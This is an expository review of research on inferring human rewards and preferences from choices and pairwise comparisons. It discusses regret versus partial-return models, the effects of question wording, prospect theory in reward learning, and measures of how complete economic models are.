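Someone who always accepts the £4 may be a perfect planner who likes taking £4. She may want the opposite and choose the worst action for her goals every time. Or she may want nothing and take the £4 out of a fixed routine. Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help find the right one, because these three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a short rule. A realistic account of a person's goals and mistakes has to describe more, so it is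 probably more complex.

Separating the two therefore requires assumptions that the behaviour does not supply. Researchers who infer rewards usually assume that people choose almost optimally, with random errors. Experimenters pay participants for points and assume that they want points. Researchers can also assume that goals stay the same when only the difficulty changes, so that if a person chooses differently with more time or a clearer display, the difference reflects her planning. Those willing to trust self-reports can also use what people say they want or later call a mistake. All of these assumptions seem reasonable in a laboratory, but each could be wrong for a particular person.

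With such assumptions, it is possible to estimate goals and errors together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) do this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They write down a family of people who may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight, and use Bayes' rule to infer everything at once:

$$P(\text{goals, beliefs, discounting}\mid\text{choices})\;\propto\;P(\text{choices}\mid\text{goals, beliefs, discounting})\,P(\text{goals, beliefs, discounting})$$

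In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a town with a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. If she takes the direct route to the café and ends up in the doughnut shop on the way, she was probably tempted and did not foresee it. If she takes a detour that avoids the shop, she probably did foresee the temptation. A model without these errors could explain the first choice only by a preference for doughnuts and the second only by a preference for longer walks. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such behaviour, the explanations largely agreed with the inferences from their model, which includes these errors.

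The method can find only the errors that the analyst has specified. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, participants who were in a certain box with one move left could gain 20 points or lose 20. They chose the loss on about 40 percent of such trials, apparently because it led to a box that had often been a step toward the largest gain. An analyst who allowed for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, but not for this attraction, would have to treat these moves as random slips or infer that people will give up 40 points to stand in a particular box.

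## What people respond to when they compare two courses of action

Most reward learning assumes that people compare segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. If people also care about where a segment leads, the learned rewards can be wrong, as in the example of the chess player and the queen.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the assumption with a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Driving onto a coin earns $1 and hitting a roadblock costs $1. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the game. People recruited online learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared pairs of short segments, mostly three moves long. They could pick either segment, answer "same" or say they couldn't tell.

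Suppose two vans start from the same cell. The first drives three cells towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. The second drives back and forth over two coins, which stay in place, and ends one cell further from the destination than it started. Its partial return is 0, which is 3 higher. But the first van has saved $3 of later driving, while the second has added $1. When the change in position is included, the first van does better by 1, which is also the difference in regret. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs for which the partial return and regret models predict different preferences.

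The analysis excluded 58 of the 143 participants because they did badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 because they at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. Both models treat hitting a sheep as a very bad outcome, so the exclusions probably make both appear to fit human choices better than they do. The results describe the third of participants who understood the game best.

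Knox and colleagues knew the rewards because they had taught them to the participants, so each model had only one number to fit, a scale factor that serves as $\lambda$ in the logit rule. They used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the factor on nine tenths of the answers, computing the loss on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been the test set.

| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
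|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret improves on guessing by about 70 percent more than partial return does, but both gains are modest in absolute terms. A well-calibrated model with the same confidence in every prediction would be right 74 percent of the time at regret's loss of 0.57, and 69 percent of the time at partial return's loss of 0.62.

Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable. An answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the sum however good the model is, and people may disagree about a pair. The 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, so too few answers are repeated to estimate the best achievable loss well. It is therefore unclear how much of the predictable part of people's answers regret captures. The gap between the two models also depends on the choice of pairs, and would probably be smaller for pairs drawn at random because the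 models would disagree less often.

Knox and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the scale factor or the logit rule. They took only the pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount, \$1 in one version and \$2 in another. If people respond to partial return alone, nothing else about the segments should affect their answers to these pairs. But people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of 0.3 or more. This is the clearest evidence in the study that people respond to more than partial return.

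### From the answers to a reward function

In practice, an analyst doesn't know the rewards and has to learn them from the answers. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for each learned reward function. They scored each policy by the true rewards, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1.

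With 181 or more comparisons, both models always led to a score above 0.9, and the regret model nearly always led to a slightly better policy. With about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model led to a score above 0.9 more often than the other model did. A wrong preference model therefore seems to increase the data needed more than it lowers final performance, at least in a game whose reward function has only six numbers to learn.

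The result for partial return depended on extra data, however. With the first 1,437 comparisons, partial return led to policies worse than random driving, while regret always led to near-optimal ones. Knox and colleagues then collected the other 375 specifically to improve partial return's performance. Pairs in which one van finishes early help to fix the constant that comparisons of equally long segments leave undetermined.

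Knox and colleagues also tried a score that adds the value of the final position to the partial return but ignores the starting position. Regret did as well or better at learning rewards. This suggests that people take some account of how good the van's starting position was, although performance at learning rewards is only indirect evidence of how people judge.

### What a taught goal leaves out

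The participants learned that the aim was to make money and how much each event was worth, so the study shows how people use a goal they are given. It doesn't test whether a reward function can describe people's own priorities, such as how a driver weighs a scratched bumper against a late arrival.

Every move also had a certain result, so the answers reveal nothing about attitudes to risk, nor about whether people judge decisions or results.

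A simpler rule, preferring the van that gets closer to the destination, might also account for much of regret's advantage. The destination is worth far more than anything else on the map, so the value of a position depends mainly on the number of cells left to drive. Someone following the simpler rule will therefore make much the same choices as someone who computes regret. To separate the two rules, the game would need enough positions that are close to the destination but bad, such as dead ends behind expensive brick.

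### Changing the answers while the goal stays the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether they could get people to follow either model. They used versions of the same game, taught everyone the rewards, and changed only how people made the comparisons.

In one experiment, researchers showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, without telling them to use it, while 42 saw neither. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and named the quantity in the question, for example asking which path had the highest "score so far". In a third, they changed only the question, which was usually "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, which path "reflects better decision-making". They also repeated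 the training experiment, but had people learn the method in the delivery game and then compare segments from a new spaceship game with different rewards.

The table shows the share of answers that an error-free version of each model predicts correctly. "Before" refers to a separate group that received no intervention, and "after" refers to the group that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steered towards that model.

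| Intervention | People per group | Partial return, before | Partial return, after | Regret, before | Regret, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to use it | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train in one game, test in another | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

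Displaying the quantity had large effects in both directions, but their exact size is uncertain because the groups judged different pairs. The training and rewording experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs. Training worked for both models within the delivery game. Rewording the question moved people significantly towards partial return, but not towards regret.

Training in regret also failed to carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people trained in regret rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, against 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also rated themselves less able to work out the quantity they had been taught. Training also had little room to improve agreement with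 regret, since untrained people already agreed with it 73 percent of the time in the new game, and even direct training in the delivery game had raised agreement only to 75 percent.

The trained participants' opinions are consistent with this. After the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked them how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in regret averaged 6.3 and those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. People can follow partial return when told to, but many apparently don't think it identifies the better path.

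Closer agreement with a model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained in partial return gave answers that matched that model much better than the untrained group's did, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what partial return can identify. In the spaceship game, the learned rewards improved after people were trained in regret, even though agreement with regret did not rise.

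These experiments are small. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, although a group of ten people gave about 50 answers each, so the reported p-values overstate the certainty of the results. Many participants were also excluded, at uneven rates. In the training experiment, 9 of 19 people in the untrained group failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 in the group trained in regret. In the rewording experiment, 33 of 60 failed. The large effects of displaying the quantity and of training in partial return would probably hold up under a stricter analysis, but the 10-point effect of rewording might not.

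### A version with chance

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game to separate decisions from results. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, which is a good gamble when the van is far from the destination but a bad one when it is close. If a van close to the destination enters a tunnel and happens to come out even closer, the bad decision still counts as regret, even though the van's expected return has gone up.

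Ten people per group compared segments under one of three questions: the usual one, the one about better decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither new question moved answers significantly towards its intended model, but the one about which path to start with moved them significantly towards the regret model. With so few people and several comparisons, this could easily be chance. If the shift is real, it shows how hard it is to predict what a question will make people think about.

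The experiment tested whether wording changes people's judgments, and it is too small to settle whether they naturally judge decisions or results. So the regret model's lower loss in the original game still can't be counted as evidence that people ignore luck.

### If the question decides which model fits

People's answers changed during the experiments even though the rewards stayed the same. On this evidence, a preference model describes how a person answers a particular question on a particular screen, rather than the person in general, as a descriptive model usually does.

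Regret still predicted more answers than partial return in all four groups without an intervention, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Even when the question was about immediate outcomes, people's answers correlated with the change in the van's position. By default, people seem to attend to where a segment leads, and changing the wording of the question weakens this tendency without removing it.

The question people are asked limits what an analyst can infer from a good fit. If a researcher finds that partial return fits answers about immediate outcomes well, she has learned that people can answer the question she asked. To predict how the same people would drive, she needs a question that makes them weigh the same things they weigh when driving, and she can check this only by also watching them drive. A similar problem arose in Heimer and colleagues' experiment, where asking gamblers for limits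 led them to plan differently than they did when deciding one bet at a time.

The effect of wording on people's answers could also be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately asking different questions, because the answers contain different information. Comparisons by partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while those by regret show whether buying the ticket was a good idea.

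### What the judge expects after the segment ends

The regret model gives each position the value it would have if the driver behaved perfectly from then on. People who watch a van or a car may expect something else. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the perfect driver with the one the judge has in mind. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the AI training method that uses such comparisons.) The score of a segment becomes

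$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the judge expects the driver to follow. If she expects perfect driving, this equals regret with a minus sign.

For example, a safe road is worth 0, and a risky road leads to a junction where one turn gains 10 and the other loses 10. Under the regret model, the risky road is better because a perfect driver always takes the turn that gains 10. A judge who expects drivers to take that turn 90 percent of the time values the junction at 8 and also prefers the risky road. A judge who expects it only 40 percent of the time values the junction at −2 and prefers the safe road. The two judges may have the same goals and attitude to risk.

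Dandekar and colleagues used videos from a driving simulator to test whether such beliefs matter. They randomly assigned people to see a car driving well and overtaking safely, a car drifting across lanes and crashing, or no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of other videos. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but one drove faster and left less room for mistakes. In one pair, one car overtook a slow vehicle and the other stayed behind it. The researchers told participants that their answers would help to improve a self-driving car.

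Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 per group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This delta means that when one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

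Partial return has trouble explaining this result. All groups judged videos from the same set, so if the reward function is the same, the sums within the segments are too. Something outside the segments must have changed the answers. A belief about the car's abilities is a plausible but less certain explanation. Right after the introductory video, people who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about the car's skills, as rated by the language model GPT-4. But a crash may also remind people of the dangers of driving in general and make safety matter more to them, which would change the reward function. Showing a crash by a different car could separate these explanations, since it should affect the answers only if the crash acts as a general reminder.

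Dandekar and colleagues also kept only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence, to remove careless responses. However, the introductory video may have affected which answers people felt sure about, so the groups may no longer be comparable as they were after random assignment. The study is good evidence that context outside the segment affects comparisons, but weaker evidence for the particular formula, which the researchers did not test against bootstrapped return or any other model.

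This result makes it harder to learn people's attitudes to risk from their comparisons. An analyst who assumes perfect driving after the segment will interpret a judge's low opinion of the car as a dislike of speed or risk. Mistaken beliefs about the map distorted the learned reward in the same way in Marklund and Van Roy's example, but here the distortion can come from doubts about the driver, even when the judge knows the map perfectly.

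### Moments that count for more than others

Regret and beliefs add something to the sum of rewards, but psychologists who study memories of past experiences have found a problem with the sum itself. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

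If every painful second has a negative reward, the longer trial must have the lower sum, because it contains the whole shorter trial plus more pain. The value of the final position doesn't explain the choice of the longer trial either, since both trials end with the hand out of the water. The peak-end rule does explain it, because under that rule people judge an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. If the pain is 8 for the first minute and falls to 6 by the end of the longer trial, the short trial rates (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 6)/2 = 7, so the long one seems less bad.

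*All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), combined 174 effect sizes. The average of an experience's peak and end correlated at 0.58 with people's overall ratings of it, while its length had almost no correlation with them. But the plain average over all moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and end. So there is better evidence that people neglect duration than that the peak and end play any special role.

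When two segments have the same length, the average and the sum of their rewards rank them the same way, so people who neglect duration can still look as if they follow partial return. The two rankings can differ when lengths vary. An analyst who learns rewards from equally long segments and uses them to predict how people would judge a long trip and a short one is therefore assuming that people sum rewards, which they may not do. The peak-end rule may matter less when people judge a van's path on a map than when they remember pain, because on the map they can see the whole segment and count the costs.

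Some preference models now let moments count unequally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, score a segment by a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

in which a neural network learns both the weights $w_t$ and the rewards $\hat r_t$ from people's comparisons. The reward for a step may depend on the steps before it, which, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, sets this model apart from the usual sum. Kim and colleagues report that the network puts more weight on critical events, and that its rewards can train machines on control tasks where earlier methods fail. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) instead takes the importance of each moment from a model that predicts what happens next, and steers the learned rewards towards the important moments.

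Neither approach shows that people themselves weight moments in this way, because success at training a machine is only indirect evidence about human judgement. The answers also reveal only the product of weight and reward, so a moment with weight 2 and reward 3 looks the same as one with weight 1 and reward 6. And the weights that a flexible network learns can reflect people's expectations about the future. In the example of the car speeding towards a wall, the network could fit people's answers by putting a heavy weight on the last moment, even if people dislike that moment only because of the crash they expect next.

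The delivery game can separate the effects of memory from those of expectation. Suppose two vans start in the same cell and reach the destination at the same total cost, but one drives on brick early and ordinary road late, while the other does the reverse. Nothing happens after either segment, so expectations can't affect the choice, and partial return and regret both predict indifference. If people consistently prefer the van with the cheaper finish, the order of costs matters to them in its own right.

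## Which models predict human choices better?

The main version of the delivery game involved no risk, so we can't use it to compare a learned reward with prospect theory. A few studies apply prospect theory to tasks with uncertain outcomes, but several of them used simulated choices, which can show that a method works but not that people choose as the model assumes.

### Drivers, cups and a maze

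The most direct test on people comes from robotics. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares cumulative prospect theory with a model in which people maximise expected reward with some noise. Both models use the logit choice rule and differ only in the values that go into it.

In the driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for returning the car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. The light turned red either 5 or 95 percent of the time. Depending on the question, people read the probability, saw a record of what had happened to earlier drivers, or had to guess. They had either 8 seconds or as long as they liked to decide. Accelerating was the better choice on average when the chance of a red light was 5 percent, but most people stopped in every condition.

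Prospect theory can explain this. A 5 percent chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters for losses, the 5 percent chance has a weight of 0.11, and a person would pay about $41 to avoid the risk. She therefore stops if the late fine is between $25 and $41, even though accelerating would cost less on average.

Kwon and colleagues measured each model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which its cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for the observed choice shares. On the log scale they report, where lower is better, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the expected-reward model −3.3. If the logarithms are natural, these averages correspond to typical excess losses of about 0.003 and 0.037. The whole difference came from the questions with a 5 percent risk, since the models did equally well at 95 percent, where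 most people made the better choice.

Another 50 people answered an online survey about stacking cups with a robot. They could build a stable tower for a sure 20 points or an unstable one that paid 105 points but collapsed 80 percent of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, one point more than the stable tower. Most people chose the stable tower, and prospect theory predicted the choices better, with a log error of −8.7 compared with −1.3 for the expected-reward model.

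This gap is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it looks. Noise alone never makes the option with the lower expected reward the more likely choice, so the expected-reward model can do no better here than predict a 50–50 split. That prediction would have an error of −1.3 if about 85 percent of people chose the stable tower. Prospect theory has enough free parameters to match almost any share, and Kwon and colleagues tested it on the same choices they used to fit it.

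With the 1992 median parameters, prospect theory would have predicted the wrong tower. It gives the 20 percent chance a weight of 0.261, which makes the unstable tower worth as much as a certain 22.8 points. Ordinary expected utility predicts the stable tower if people have curved utility. With a square-root curve, for example, the unstable tower is worth 2.0 and the stable one 4.5. The study is therefore good evidence that people don't simply maximise expected points, but it doesn't show that probability weighting or a reference point is needed to explain their choices. The reported significance tests add little, because in the survey of 50 people the degrees of freedom match the 30 random draws of each model's fitted parameters, not the number of people.

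Ten more people built towers with a real robot arm. They finished sooner when the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup they would take. People built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials, but without prospect theory the robot predicted the unstable one and kept reaching for the same cup as the person. Any model that predicted the stable tower would have given the robot the same advantage, including a rule that people choose the certain option.

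Choosing a tower or stopping at a light takes only one step. The study's only multi-step test is a maze game in its appendix, which 17 people played twice with different mazes. Players could see the walls and rewards of two overlapping grids, but didn't know which grid they were in. The chance was 95 percent for one grid and 5 percent for the other. They had two minutes to reach one of two goals in the fewest moves. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict the route through the other. Prospect theory gave the new routes a higher likelihood on average, and the difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

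This is better evidence than the other two tasks provide, because extra parameters don't automatically improve predictions on a new maze. The choices also fit the theory both when people took a risk and when they avoided one. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 people chose a 5 percent chance of 25 points over a sure 2. But 15 of the 17 preferred a safe route worth about 0.9 to one that paid 1.6 with a 5 percent risk of losing 10, although the second route was worth more on average. The 1992 median parameters predict both majorities. Expected utility can explain the first only if utility rises faster and faster with gains, which is the opposite of the usual finding. However, with so few people, at least 12 of the 17 would choose the gamble by chance about 7 percent of the time.

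The maze experiment also does not show how people apply decision weights over several steps. The fitted model transforms values and probabilities only for the next move and values later squares by their ordinary expected reward. Kwon and colleagues did not compare this method with weighting the final outcomes once or weighting at every stage.

### Prospect theory inside a learned reward

In all of these tasks, the researchers knew the rewards. Reward learning is for cases where they don't, and there they can mistake a person's attitude to risk for part of the reward. Suppose a robot can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a shortcut that gains 1 with probability 0.98 and causes a collision with probability 0.02. If a judge is indifferent between the two, expected utility implies that the collision has a reward of −49. But if she follows prospect theory with typical parameters, she is indifferent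 when that reward is only −6.6, because she overweights the small chance of a collision and weighs losses more heavily than gains.

An analyst who assumes expected utility would therefore infer a reward of −49 for a collision instead of −6.6. The inferred reward fits her answer but gives wrong predictions when the odds change. If she had to choose between a guaranteed collision and a guaranteed delay with a reward of −10, she would choose the collision, but the analyst would predict that she chooses the delay.

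Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested a remedy with simulated judges. A robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces, and can take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action in each scene 50 times to sample its possible outcomes, and described each outcome by five features: the closest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, the smoothness of the path and the number of collisions. The reward of an outcome $o_i$ is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta^\top\phi(o_i)$, and the analyst has to learn the weights $\theta$.

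A simulated judge then compares two actions by the logit rule. The value of an action is one of

$$V_{\text{EU}}=\sum_i p_i\,\theta^\top\phi(o_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad V_{\text{CPT}}=\sum_i \omega_i\,v\big(\theta^\top\phi(o_i)-b\big)$$

where $b$ is the reference point, $v$ the value curve of prospect theory and $\omega_i$ the decision weights. The judge who uses the formula on the left is neutral towards risk. The other formula comes with two risk profiles. One uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 medians. The other, called "Strong", has a loss aversion of 3 instead of 2.25, an exponent of 0.80 instead of 0.88, and a weighting curve that departs further from the stated probabilities.

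The profiles differ most on rare accidents. A loss of 1 that occurs in one of the 50 simulated outcomes counts as 0.02 in the risk-neutral profile, about 0.17 in the profile with the 1992 medians, and about 0.41 in the Strong profile. Tung and colleagues use the 1992 medians in Prelec's weighting curve, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated them for a different formula, so even the milder profile only approximates the typical person of 1992.

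Two learners trained on the judges' comparisons. One assumed expected utility and learned only the weights, while the other learned the weights and the parameters of prospect theory together. Each was evaluated by its regret, the value its chosen action gave up by the judge's own standard, in scenes outside the training data. Each learner did best with the judge who used its own formula. When the judge followed prospect theory, the matching learner kept improving with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. When the judge was risk-neutral, the extra parameters only made learning less efficient.

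A learner that uses the true formula should perform better, so the result doesn't indicate which judge is more like a person. Tung and colleagues leave tests on people to future work. The result does show that more data from the same kind of comparisons will not necessarily correct a wrong assumption about risk. Using the method with people would require a way to show them the range of possible outcomes, because a single video shows only one, while the simulated judge's choices depend on all 50. Each comparison also concerns a single action, so the simulation doesn't address how people would plan over several steps.

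### Inferring attitudes to risk from behaviour

Some earlier work inferred attitudes to risk from a person's behaviour over many steps instead of from comparisons. In *Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) model the person as a learner who passes each surprise through a curve, as in the stockbroker model of Shen and colleagues, and search for the curve that best fits the behaviour. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds proofs and a fuller theory.

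Here, too, the choices were simulated. In one example, a simulated player crosses a grid to reach a reward of 1 while avoiding trap squares that carry a penalty of 1. Each move goes in the intended direction with 93 percent probability, so a short path close to the traps is risky. In the other, passengers decide whether to take a ride now or wait for the price to fall. The prices and travel times came from Uber data for Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated, so the example cannot show how people respond to those prices.

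The grid example has a useful lesson about comparing models. Ratliff and Mazumdar generated 10,000 journeys by a player with prospect theory's value curve, then fitted three curves to them. They measured how far the predicted action probabilities were from the true ones, averaged over the squares:

| Curve fitted to the simulated player | Average error | Finds her most likely path |
|---|---|---|
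| Prospect theory | 0.026 | Yes |
| Logarithmic curve of a similar shape | 0.021 | No |
| Exponential curve with one parameter | 0.095 | Yes |

The logarithmic curve had the lowest error even though a different curve generated the data. This is probably because prospect theory's curve becomes infinitely steep at the reference point when its exponent is below 1, which makes it hard for the search to find the best parameters. A correct model can therefore rank lower because it is harder to fit. The ranking also depends on the score, since the exponential curve identified the player's most likely path and the logarithmic curve did not.

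A more recent model lets choices depend on what a person has already earned. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli assume that people maximise the expected utility of their total reward. Someone who has already earned €1,000 may choose a gamble that pays €150 or nothing over a safe €50, but take the €50 if she has earned nothing yet.

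Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 lab members a complete description of a five-step problem and asked what they would do at each step for each amount earned so far. Ten of the 15 let their choices depend on the amount. The participants only stated what they would do and didn't play. The questions also drew attention to past earnings, and anyone who answered inconsistently by accident would count as responding to them. The lay summary of *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* claims that its utility model outperforms existing approaches. The main evidence from people is this count, which shows that a model without a running total is too simple, but not that this particular utility model predicts better than prospect theory.

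Lazzati and Metelli's theoretical results are a stronger contribution. The researchers prove that two utility curves can perfectly explain the same behaviour in one problem but recommend entirely different policies when the transition probabilities or rewards change. The difficulty with learned rewards therefore remains even when the analyst knows the rewards and only has to learn the attitude to risk. Behaviour in every possible problem of a given size would determine the curve uniquely.

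In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues drew on prospect theory to propose a loss for training language models. *Humanline* (2025) describes this training as moving desirable outputs above a reference point and undesirable ones below it. A model's success after such training does not test how well the theory predicts sequential choices, because there is no sequence of human choices to predict.

### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

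Comparisons between two models show which is better, but both may be poor. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use the term completeness for the measure mentioned earlier, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive rule:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{lowest achievable error}}$$

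The working-paper version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, applies it to 179 students in Zurich who stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Every lottery had two possible outcomes. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout, and the lowest achievable error comes from a table of the average answer to each lottery. The errors are average squared differences between prediction and answer, for choices outside the data used for fitting:

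| Prediction | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table of average answers | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility achieves 11 percent of the possible reduction in prediction error (4.14 of 38.23), and prospect theory achieves 95 percent (36.43). Prospect theory is still off by about 8.2 francs in a typical answer, but no model that uses only the lottery could get this much below 8.1, because the rest of the error comes from differences between people and from noise.

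One lottery illustrates the advantage. It paid 20 francs with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise, so its average payout was 19. The students valued it at 15.16 on average. Prospect theory predicts 15.37 with the 1992 medians, which come from different students and different lotteries. However, individual answers ranged from 1 to 20.

A completeness of 95 percent could also mean that the model is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes a companion measure, restrictiveness, based on how badly the best-fitting version of a model fits made-up behaviour. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, calculates both measures for the 25 lotteries over gains from the same experiment. The general form of prospect theory rules out less than that of expected utility, scoring 0.14 against 0.34 on a scale where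 a model that can fit any set of answers scores 0.

Einsiedler then asks how well each theory predicts if nobody fits it to the new data. She draws the parameters from the range of values that earlier studies found and averages the errors. The naive rule here is the midpoint between the two prizes. The table includes disappointment aversion, which typically gives the better prize less weight than its probability:

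| Model | Fitted to other students in the experiment | Parameters drawn from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 49% | 49% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 97% | 64% |

Prospect theory still predicts best, but its lead over expected utility shrinks from 36 percentage points to 12. About a third of prospect theory's completeness comes from fitting its parameters to the group whose choices it predicts.

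The right-hand column is a harsh test because it averages the errors of individual draws instead of measuring the error of their average prediction. This choice can make a large difference. When Einsiedler draws prospect theory's parameters evenly from their whole permitted range, a typical draw predicts worse than the midpoint, but the average of all the predictions is 81 percent complete. The literature values are also not fully independent of the test, because the meta-analysis that produced them includes this experiment, though only as one of 166 papers.

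Completeness also depends heavily on the naive rule used as the baseline, so saying that a model captures a given share of human behaviour means little without naming that rule. On the 25 gain lotteries, expected utility is 62 percent complete compared with the midpoint but only 24 percent complete compared with the average payout. The same change of baseline lowers prospect theory's completeness only from 97 to 95 percent.

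A model that predicts the average answer well may still predict individuals poorly. Einsiedler finds that expected utility and disappointment aversion predict an individual's answers worse than a rule that uses no information about the person. Prospect theory does best for individuals too. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* sorts the students into three groups by attitude to risk and fits prospect theory to each. The theory's completeness, measured against the best prediction for each group, is 98, 88 and 92 percent, so it also captures most of what is predictable within groups.

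### Single gambles are the easy case

All of these completeness figures concern single lotteries with two outcomes. Even small changes in the problems can affect how complete a model is. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* also examines a model of how people play games they have not seen before. The model is 68 percent complete for one set of games and 97 percent complete for another, in which one action is clearly better against a random opponent.

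The same work includes a task with a sequence of actions, but the actions had no consequences. People tried to produce strings of eight coin flips that looked random, and a model had to predict the last flip from the first seven. The best model was only 24 percent complete. Seven flips have 128 possible sequences, so the 21,975 strings contained about 170 examples of each on average, enough to tabulate what people chose next. A problem with four actions and ten steps has more than a million possible sequences. Most would never occur in an experiment, so researchers would need to limit the situations or assume that people act alike in similar ones. This is probably one reason good estimates of completeness exist for lotteries but not for multi-step choices.

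Larger data sets have improved predictions for single gambles. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, constraining some networks to follow the form of existing theories. The networks predicted best when the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. Ori Plonsky and colleagues instead calculate quantities from a psychological model of risky choice and give them to a learning algorithm, which corrects the model's mistakes. This hybrid predicted better than networks trained on the choices alone. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* notes that algorithms of this kind have sometimes brought only modest improvements, perhaps because the remaining variation is noise. These results, too, come from choices between gambles, not plans with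 several stages, although some of the competition data include repeated choices with feedback.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, covers a much wider range of tasks. It is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models did. The experiments included the two-step task that Gagne and Dayan reanalysed. Centaur still predicted choices well when a new cover story replaced that task's spaceships with magic carpets.

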